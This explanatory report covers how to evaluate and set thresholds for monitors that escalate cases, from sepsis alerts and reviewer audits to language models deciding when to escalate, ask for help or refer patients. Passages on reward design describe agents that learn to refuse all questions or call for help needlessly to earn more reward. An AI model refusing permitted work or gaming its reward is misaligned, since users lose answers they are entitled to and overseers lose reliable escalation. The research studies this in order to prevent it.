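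A model's score can also depend on which predictions evaluators include. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a different sepsis model, trained on American records, on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 when the researchers included every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they used one prediction per patient, made six hours before onset. The hourly figure on the American data had been 0.84. Another common method uses each patient's highest score. According to the study, this can skew results if septic and other patients stay for different lengths of time, because a longer stay gives a patient more chances to reach a high score by luck.

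### Finding the misses

Nearly all of these measures require a count of misses, which is the hardest count to obtain because people rarely check the cases a monitor let pass. Suppose the team finds only three of the broad monitor's ten misses. It would count 90 catches and three misses, and report a miss rate of 3% instead of 10%. If it found the same share of the strict monitor's 50 misses, it would report a miss rate of 23% instead of 50%.

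The direct remedy is to pick unflagged cases at random and have people examine them as carefully as they would examine alerts. Finding no dangers in such an audit does not prove that there are none. If a share *q* of the unflagged cases is dangerous, the chance that *n* random cases include no danger is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

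$$(1-q)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a team audits 300 unflagged cases and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all unflagged cases are dangerous. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The broad monitor leaves 94,915 events unflagged, so a 1% limit still allows 949 missed dangers. Since the monitor caught only 90, its miss rate could be as high as 91% even though the audit found no dangers. To lower the limit to 100 misses, auditors would have to check about 2,850 unflagged events without finding a danger. At five minutes each, that would take almost 240 hours, and the miss rate could still be as high as 53%. When dangers are this rare, a small random audit can't show that a monitor is good, though it can reveal a very bad one.

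Auditors can learn more from the same effort by focusing on cases just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. They then have to weight each miss by the number of cases it represents. If they check 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged events and find one danger, it counts as ten. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the same argument for weighting in medical studies that examine only a sample of the patients without the disease. Some of the audit should still go to low-scoring cases, because a monitor that does not recognise a type of danger will probably give it a low score.

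Planted test cases measure the miss rate more cheaply. The team inserts cases that it knows to be dangerous and counts how many the monitor flags. If the broad monitor flags 90 of 100 planted dangers, its true miss rate on such cases is probably between 6% and 17%. Combined with the number of real dangers caught, this also gives an estimate of the real misses:

$$\text{estimated misses}=\text{dangers caught}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

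For 90 real dangers caught, the estimate is ten, with a range of roughly 5 to 19. This is far more precise than the limit of 100 from an audit of 2,850 events.

Testing a monitor with planted cases gives an accurate result only if those cases are as hard to detect as real ones. A team that plants copies of dangers its monitor has already caught will overestimate the monitor's performance. Past misses and new cases written by outside experts make better tests, but neither will include a danger that nobody has thought of. A random audit can find such a danger, so audits are still necessary even though planting cases is cheaper.

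### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold people actually use. It should also report the number of dangerous cases used to calculate the miss rate and how the evaluators looked for misses. The base rate should be included because a reader at another site can't work out how many alerts will be real without it. The evaluation should also include the number of alerts per reviewer per day, which shows whether reviewers could keep up.

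People who use the same monitor may disagree about how bad a miss is, so an evaluation needs to give the range of cost ratios over which each option has the lowest total cost, not just the result at one ratio. Readers can then apply their own ratio. In the invented stream, using no monitor is best only if a miss costs less than a false alarm. The strict monitor is best up to a ratio of about 124, the broad monitor from there to about 9,490, and reviewing every event above that. A team that can't decide between ratios of 200 and 2,000 doesn't need to, since the broad monitor is best at both.

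The report should also state whether it counts patients, cases or individual alerts. At the University of Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, Epic's second version is better than no alerts if the cost ratio is above about 7, counting each patient once. The ratio has to be above 68 if each score above the threshold counts separately and sepsis must follow within four hours.

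## Training a monitor for unequal error costs

A team that knows roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can build that cost ratio into training, so that errors on dangerous cases count for more. Or it can train the monitor to estimate probabilities as accurately as possible, then use the ratio to set the alert threshold. Both methods would lead to the same decisions if the monitor learned perfectly, but real monitors don't, so the choice affects what they learn.

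### Two places to put the costs

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. The usual loss is log loss. If the model gives a case probability *p* of being dangerous, the loss is −log *p* when the case is dangerous and −log(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. A model minimises its average log loss by giving the true probability, so ordinary training already favours calibration.

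The simplest way to build in the costs is a class weight, which multiplies the loss on every dangerous case by *w*. The model then does best by overstating the danger. If the true probability is *q*, its best output is

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

With a weight of 99, a true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%. A 50% threshold on the weighted output therefore gives the same decisions as a 1% threshold on the true probability.

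Resampling has a similar effect but changes the data instead of the loss. Engineers copy dangerous cases, discard harmless ones, or use a method called SMOTE to create artificial dangerous cases that lie between real ones. By Elkan's formula, keeping one in every 99 harmless cases moves the right cut-off from 1% to 50%.

Focal loss, another common choice, multiplies each case's loss by (1 − *p*ₜ)^γ, where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With γ at 2, a case that the model gets right with 90% confidence contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss. Focal loss directs training towards hard cases, whether dangerous or harmless, so it does not encode a cost ratio. Its outputs also need recalibrating before being compared with a threshold.

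Teams can easily combine the two approaches by accident. A team that trains with a weight of 99 and then applies a 1% threshold counts the costs twice, and escalates as if a miss were about 9,800 times as bad as a false alarm. Applying the costs after training also lets hospitals with different cost ratios share one model and each set its own threshold.

### Weighted training on X-rays and photographs

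*Misaligned by Design*, by the economists Autor, Caplin, Martin and Marx, compares the two approaches directly. The economists used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and trained two versions of a neural network on 70% of them. For the first version, they gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other label. They trained the second without weights and then converted its predictions with the many-label form of the formula above. They scored both versions by the weighted loss, the same quantity that weighted training tries to minimise.

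They ran each version five times, then repeated the comparison for other diseases and for two sets of everyday photographs. The table shows the averages. Lower loss is better. The decision score adds up the correct final labels using the same weights, so higher is better.

| Label with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Decision score, weighted | Decision score, adjusted |
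|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal matter in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Maple tree (photographs) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |
| Cat (photographs) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |

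Training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave a lower loss than weighted training for every label. For all but infiltration, even the worst adjusted run had a lower loss than the best weighted run. The adjustment was essential, because without it the unweighted pneumonia predictions scored worse than those from weighted training.

Final decisions changed much less than the losses did, and for two diseases they did not improve at all, because a prediction can get better without crossing the cut-off. The 27% gain for cats reduced a loss that was already tiny, and it barely affected how many cats the model recognised. A monitor that only escalates or stays silent benefits from better decisions, so the right-hand columns better show what its owner would gain.

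In the economists' explanation, a model has to learn how likely each label is and choose an output based on what it has learned. Weighting gives the right incentive for the choice but can weaken the incentive to learn. At a weight of 99, a true probability of 10% becomes an output of 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. These outputs are so close that telling such patients apart reduces the training loss only slightly, so training does little to strengthen the image features that distinguish them. Scaling up all the weights does not help, because engineers then have to take smaller training steps.

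This explanation is incomplete. At a 1% threshold, a monitor would escalate both of those patients anyway, so confusing them does no harm unless the neglected features would also have helped with patients near 1%. Near 1%, weighting strengthens the incentive to tell cases apart. Suppose a model learns to split a group of cases with probability close to *q* into slightly riskier and slightly safer halves. The weighted loss then falls by *w*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*) times as much as the ordinary loss. With a weight of 99, this ratio is 50 at 1%, about 9 at 10% and about 2 at 50%. *Misaligned by Design* acknowledges that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might therefore suit problems where the early learning is easy.

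Noise may explain part of the result, because only 0.3% of the training images, about 200, showed pneumonia, and each counted 99 times. The economists reject a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are generally more precise, because the unweighted predictions did worse before conversion. But unconverted predictions would score badly on a weighted measure however much the model had learned, so noise remains a plausible cause.

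Most monitors choose between two options, and for them the difference is probably small. Three of the same economists had earlier trained models to decide only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, and found an effect that was statistically clear but of little practical importance. Elkan had conjectured in 2001 that building costs into training would make little difference.

### When weighting or resampling helps

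The case for weighting is stronger when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. If it can estimate probabilities well around 50% or around 1%, but not both, a high weight on dangerous cases favors accuracy around 1%, where a monitor with a high cost ratio makes its decisions. Weighting can also help when dangers are very rare, because neural networks usually learn from small batches of cases. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, 98% of batches of 16 contain no dangerous cases. Resampling makes dangerous cases appear more regularly, but copying 50 of them 100 times adds no new information.

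Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found modest support for these methods in five public datasets and two kinds of tree-based model. The average AUROC was 0.850 with no correction, 0.861 with class weights and 0.867 with SMOTE. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose only slightly, from 5.2 percentage points with no correction to 5.8 with class weights and 6.1 with SMOTE. Discarding harmless cases did worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.839 and a calibration error of 18.6 points. In the dataset with 70 harmless cases for each dangerous one, discarding raised the calibration error from 0.8 points to 39.5, mostly because it left only about 50 training cases.

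Liu repaired the SMOTE models' probabilities by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies, which cut the calibration error to 2.1 points. However, fitting the curve required 30% of the training data, and the AUROC fell to 0.848, no better than without any correction. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so an uncorrected model might have done just as well after recalibration.

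Medical studies are less favourable to resampling. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examined published clinical prediction tasks and found that resampling changed AUROC negligibly at best and often made the predicted probabilities much worse. A review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), describes a study of 1,566 models built on four health databases, in which over- and undersampling generally did not raise AUROC and led the models to overestimate risk. It also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the resulting miscalibration.

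According to both papers, lowering the threshold catches just as many extra dangers without changing the probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a calibration measure, so some may have credited SMOTE with gains that a different threshold would have produced.

Training the monitor normally and then setting its threshold according to error costs is the better default. A team with a simple model or very few dangerous cases should still try weighted training, provided it compares the weighted and unweighted monitors by total cost, each at its own best threshold.

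### Training against a reviewer's errors

Both approaches train a monitor to recognise danger without considering who reviews its alerts. But the best threshold, 1/(*sR*), depends on the share *s* of dangers that reviewers stop, which can vary by type of case. Suppose the cost ratio *R* is 100, and reviewers stop 80% of dangerous file deletions but only 10% of dangerous scripts. The threshold is then 1.25% for deletions and 10% for scripts. A deletion with a 5% chance of being dangerous should therefore go to these reviewers, but a script with the same chance should not. The system would do better to block the script or send it to someone who can read it.

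Learning to defer is one way to train a model for this situation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) jointly trains a model to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand over to an expert. The model should hand over a case when its own expected error is higher than the expert's. The training data therefore need to include the expert's answer to each case as well as the correct one. In effect, "defer" becomes an extra label, and each case the expert got right is an example of when to use it.

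A plain count of the team's errors is a poor training loss, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers use a smoother substitute and try to prove that it is consistent. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) calls a substitute consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the true loss. A real model can represent only some functions, so the paper also requires training to find a model and hand-over rule that make no errors, if such a pair can be represented.

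*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes that early guarantees of this kind applied only to plain classification error, where a miss counts the same as a false alarm, and provides losses for general costs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers several experts, each with their own cost, and includes a two-stage version that adds a hand-over rule to an existing classifier. Hospitals and companies that buy their monitors would probably need the two-stage version.

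The main obstacle is collecting the reviewers' answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the number needed by asking people only about cases where the candidate models of their errors disagree. When dangers are rare, a team still can't learn from two or three examples which dangerous scripts its reviewers miss. Reviewers' error patterns also change as they tire, and fatigue-aware methods such as FALCON are designed to account for this.

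### Learning only from escalated cases

Teams usually retrain a monitor on cases it has already handled. If only escalated cases are labeled, the dangers the monitor missed never appear in the new data as dangers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, where past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a child-protection hotline where the outcome of a call is known only if a worker decides to investigate.

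Retraining can entrench a monitor's misses. The broad monitor in the invented stream let ten dangerous events pass. If the team labels everything the monitor passed as harmless, the new training data will include those ten events with the wrong label and train the monitor to pass similar ones. If the team leaves out the unflagged events, it avoids those false labels, but the new data still contain no example of what the monitor missed, and dangerous events are 18 times as common in the data as in the stream.

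Reviewers' mistakes can enter the data in the same way. If reviewers like Anthropic's paid testers supplied the labels, they would mark about 78 of the 90 flagged dangers as harmless. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that an algorithm trained on biased decisions does not always inherit the bias, but it does if its designers assume every unselected case was negative or train it to predict the human decision instead of the outcome.

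Repeatedly retraining a model on data it labelled itself can make an initial error grow. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) started with an image classifier trained on too many pictures of dogs and kept retraining it on new data that included pictures it had labelled itself. The classifier's excess of dog predictions grew faster when those pictures made up a larger share of the new data.

The same process can entrench false alarms when the monitor blocks cases. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses to open an account it suspects of fraud. The bank never finds out whether it was right, so its false alarms are labeled as fraud in the next training set. It does discover its misses, because the fraudsters use their accounts.

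The most direct remedy is to escalate some cases at random and give each one extra weight in training, to represent similar cases that nobody checked. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that this makes learning unstable when the chance of a check is small. In the invented stream, reviewing 1% of unflagged events would take 949 reviews and have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the ten misses. A miss found this way would count as 100 dangers in training. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that standard statistical corrections often fail here. These corrections rely on similar labeled cases, which may not exist for some kinds of event. Past incidents and planted dangers can fill part of the gap, as they do when a team measures its miss rate.

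### Rewarding an agent for asking

An AI agent can learn when to ask a person for help. Engineers often teach this by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The rewards imply a cost ratio between missed escalations and false alarms, whether or not the designers calculated it.

In *PACT* (2026), which trains a robot assistant, the robot earns 1 for correctly not asking and 1 − *c* for a necessary question. It loses *c* for a needless question and 1 for failing to ask when it should have. Failing to ask therefore costs 2 − *c* compared with asking, and a needless question costs 1 + *c* compared with staying silent. The implied cost ratio is

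$$R=\frac{2-c}{1+c}$$

This ratio is at most 2, even with no penalty for asking, so the robot should ask only when the probability that it needs help is above one third. *PACT* calls the penalty for a missed question strong, but a robot that could break something valuable would need a much higher ratio.

Rewards can also encourage a system to ask for help too often. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) gives an exploring robot 1 point for progress on its own and between 6 and 11 points for progress after a person steps in. The penalty for a needless alert applies only if nobody responds. With these rewards, a robot that could make progress alone would score more by calling for help whenever someone was likely to respond.

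A high penalty for asking has the opposite effect. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates when a robot should ask about a fault instead of acting on its own diagnosis. If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. This threshold falls to 59% with a penalty of 3 and 24% with a penalty of 6. With a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

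*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu et al., 2025) measured how the penalty for requesting help affected an agent doing simulated household tasks. The help came from a stronger AI model instead of a person. The table shows the results on the harder tasks.

| Price of help | Requests per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No help available | 0 | 30% |
| High | 0.4 | 47.5% |
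| Medium | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Low | 2.2 | 60% |
| Help at every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

One well-placed request per task gave most of the benefit of constant help. When the penalty for asking was lowered further, the agent made more than twice as many requests but completed no more tasks, although the results at the last two penalties differ by only one of the 40 test tasks. Min and colleagues chose the penalty by starting from a budget of requests, calculating how many requests each penalty would produce, and adjusting the penalty to fit. The forecast was accurate at the high penalty, but at the low penalty the agent asked twice as often as predicted.

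A designer can also set the budget for requests directly. *Learning to Trust* (2025) suggests combining a hard cap with a penalty for each request. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) penalises only the questions beyond a set number. Its agents completed more tasks with a larger allowance, but also asked more questions than the tasks required.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) rewarded useful questions more than they penalised useless ones. Their coding tasks each had three to five gaps that only a person could fill. The agent gained 0.3 for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant one, and received up to 1 point at the end for the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, asking a question raised the agent's expected reward if the question had more than about a 15% chance of being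 useful. After training, the model asked about more of the gaps and wasted fewer questions, including in a type of task it had not trained on. But every task required questions, so the experiment does not show whether the model would refrain from asking when it already had the information it needed.

A single fixed penalty also ignores how busy the person is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and can also search for answers themselves. It proves that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. An agent with other work may be right to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. The paper's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

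Even a well-chosen reward can fail during training. A common scheme for language models gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximised its score would answer only when its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). *TIAR* (2026) points out that the usual choice of λ = 1 fixes this threshold at 50%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions training pushes the model to refuse everything. The main condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. Refusing then scores better overall, so the model learns to refuse easy questions along with hard ones. Once it almost never answers, it gets almost no feedback that could correct it. The standard safeguard that keeps a model close to its original behaviour weakens at the same rate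 as this feedback.

They tested this on a small language model with 500 questions it could nearly always answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1%, although it still got at least 94% right when forced to answer. A larger model stopped answering just as quickly and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can cancel the penalty chosen for wrong answers. The method compares several attempts at one question and rescales their rewards, so if only one attempt gives an answer and that answer is wrong, it counts the same whatever the penalty. The model's threshold for answering then drifts to 50% confidence, even if a penalty of 4.5 should have put it at 82%.

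Their remedy is to apply the costs after training. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it is rewarded for correct answers and accurate confidence. A threshold determines which answers to withhold only once the model is in use. With this training, the small model answered more questions and got more of them right.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reached a different result by building the penalty into training. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while refusals rose to 34%. Whenever errors carried a penalty, these models scored higher than one that had learned to state its confidence and refused when that confidence fell below a threshold. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 briefly refused 97% of the easy ones before recovering, and one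 trained with a penalty of 20 came to refuse everything.

The two findings are partly compatible. A model that is wrong 11.4% of the time still gains by answering everything until the penalty reaches about 8, so the milder penalties did not meet Che and colleagues' main condition for collapse. The mathematics model with a penalty of 10 apparently met it but still answered most questions, so the condition does not always lead to collapse in practice. A team that uses a high penalty to train an agent that can escalate should track how often the agent escalates easy cases, because the average reward can rise while the agent is learning to escalate everything.

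## How language models decide whether to escalate

Hospitals choose the score at which Epic's sepsis model triggers an alert. A chatbot that tells someone to wait two days before seeing a doctor also applies a threshold, but nobody set it as a number. The model's training and the wording of the prompt determine it. To find the threshold, someone has to vary how dangerous or uncertain the cases are and record where the answers change.

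Asking a model how confident it is may not help catch missed escalations. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) asked each chatbot to rate the urgency of psychiatric cases and state its confidence. About 96% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent than they were.

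### Implicit thresholds in eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju worked out when an AI agent should hand a decision to a person, and measured when eight language models actually do so. They used records of real human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each prompt described a case and gave a simple prediction rule with its accuracy (for example, lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

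All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at very different accuracy levels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last column shows the cost ratio that would justify each threshold, which is the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of an escalation.

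| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

Model size did not predict the escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would unintentionally lower its effective cost ratio from 11 to 2.

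The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. The figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. A threshold above 100% comes from extending the fitted line and means the model tended to escalate even when its prediction was almost certain to be right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model now escalated as often as it had when told that the rule was 90% accurate, they inferred that it was treating its own predictions as 90% accurate. By this measure, the models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average was nearly right, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments.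 The method assumes that a model's threshold stays the same when the figure is removed, so some of these gaps may instead reflect changes in the threshold. Either way, a team that has tested a model on one task can't assume that it will escalate at the right times on another.

### Stating the costs

The simplest way to change a model's implicit threshold is to tell it the error costs. The table shows how often two models chose correctly, with and without extra reasoning before they answered, at a cost ratio of 4, where the right threshold is 75%.

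| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62% | 65% |
| Costs added | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the cost information unless it could also reason at length. With both the information and the longer reasoning, it still made the wrong choice about one time in five. These scores count a needless escalation and a wrong decision to act as equal errors, so they don't measure the cost of the remaining mistakes.

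Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtracted the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, then multiplied that by the cost ratio. If the product was above 1, the correct answer was to escalate. The trained model then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on the film task, which they had left out of training. Unlike a classifier with costs built into its training loss, the model learns to do the calculation when it receives a case.

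However, the prompt still supplied the accuracy. Without it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84% across cost ratios from 2 to 50. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because any accuracy between 75% and 85% means acting at a ratio of 2 and escalating at a ratio of 50, so the invented number rarely changes the decision. At a ratio of 4, where the number matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it a calculation that ordinary software could do in one line, but estimating how likely a prediction is to be right remained difficult.

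Real prompts often contain no accuracy figure or cost ratio, only a general request to be careful. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested what such a request does. Eleven models received descriptions of symptoms, first with no instructions and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 sorted each reply by the action it recommended to the patient. The table shows how often four of the models failed to recommend professional care to patients who needed it, and how often they recommended it when it was unnecessary or when they should have asked for more information first.

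| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unneeded care, no instruction | Unneeded care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 18% | 62% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 5% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 6% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 8% | 16% | 43% |

The same sentence made three of these models more likely to recommend care and Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to. A designer who adds "be safe" to a prompt therefore needs to measure both missed escalations and false alarms afterwards, and again when the model changes.

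### ChatGPT Health and the two ends of the scale

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Doctors wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

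Each response had to give one of four levels of urgency. The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

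ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies and over-triaged nearly two thirds of the patients who could have stayed at home, usually by telling them to book an appointment. A general instruction to be more cautious might reduce missed emergencies, but it would probably send even more people to the doctor who don't need to go.

A system that chooses among four levels has three thresholds, and its designers could lower one while raising another. Adjusting them separately would not be enough here, because ChatGPT Health also made both errors at the boundary between urgent and emergency care. It sent 22% of the urgent cases to the emergency department and told half the emergency patients that they could wait. Most of these false alarms came from one scenario, Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face. ChatGPT Health sent these patients to the emergency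 department in 22 of 32 responses, according to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. It may have done so because sudden facial weakness can also be a sign of stroke.

The chatbot missed emergencies in two conditions that looked less dramatic, worsening asthma (28 of 32 responses) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (5 of 32). In one asthma response, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It recognised textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery) in all 128 responses. A referee noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the model looks better if these textbook emergencies are included. The miss rate across all six conditions is 17%, compared with 52% for asthma and ketoacidosis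 alone. Neither figure estimates how often real users get bad advice, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include.

Other people's opinions also affected the answers. In vignettes where two adjacent levels were both reasonable, 13% of responses changed level when a friend or relative commented, for example, that it was nothing serious, compared with 3% without such a comment. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable. Where only one level was correct, such comments did not increase under-triage. Reassurance therefore seems to matter mainly when a case is close to a threshold.

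ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard that shows users a crisis helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the helpline appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, although normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide. The helpline appeared in only four of the 14 suicide-related vignettes. An operator who checked only the chatbot's triage advice would have overlooked these misses.

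In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same vignettes on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up medical sources before it answers. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health, and over-triaged 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 65%. Comments from friends and relatives had no clear effect on its answers. All its missed emergencies were in the versions without laboratory results or other findings. It also declined to choose a triage level in 7% of responses, always for a non-urgent case described by symptoms alone. A doctor may find such a refusal useful as a request for more information, but a member of the public who gets no recommendation may not know what to do next.

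### How the form of the answer changes the miss rate

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the ChatGPT Health test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's prompt prevented this by instructing the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

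In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the test's format mattered. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex or other circumstances, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a version in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter choice or an ordinary written reply. Two AI judges assigned each written reply to one of the four levels.

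| Wording of the case | Answer | Within the accepted range, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Written reply | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Written reply | 79% | 50% |

Asking the models to answer with a single letter instead of a written reply cut the measured miss rate from 50% to 21% on the same messages. The written replies often gave conditional advice. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Because the judges were told to score the main recommendation, they often counted this as advice to see a doctor within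 24–48 hours, which made it a miss.

Conditional advice leaves part of the escalation decision to the patient. It may work well for someone who uses a meter but badly for someone who reads only the first line. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test what patients would do, so their results do not show whether the written replies were more dangerous than the letter answers or merely harder to score. In an earlier experiment with their own scenarios, the letter format created misses instead of removing them. Three models always recommended emergency care for an asthma case when they replied in writing, but they chose the right letter at most 24% of the time.

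They also questioned the label behind most of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. The one doctor who checked their results, a co-author of the criticism, did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose three doctors agreed closely on the labels, write that no experienced clinician would delay treating such a patient. If the dissenting doctor is right, 28 of the 33 misses were not clearly errors.

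The six models had a 17% miss rate on four emergency vignettes. ChatGPT Health missed one of the same four (25%) when tested without the variations. With so few vignettes, this difference means little, and the 17% rate does not show that the six models are three times better than ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions depends on whether models ask them. At 74 test points in *CARE-Bench*, the right response was to ask for missing information before recommending any level of care. The 11 models did so only 19% of the time without instructions and 34% with the short safety instruction. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. Some of those replies may also have contained questions, because Hua and colleagues assigned each reply only one action, but a patient who already has a recommendation has less reason to answer a question that follows it.

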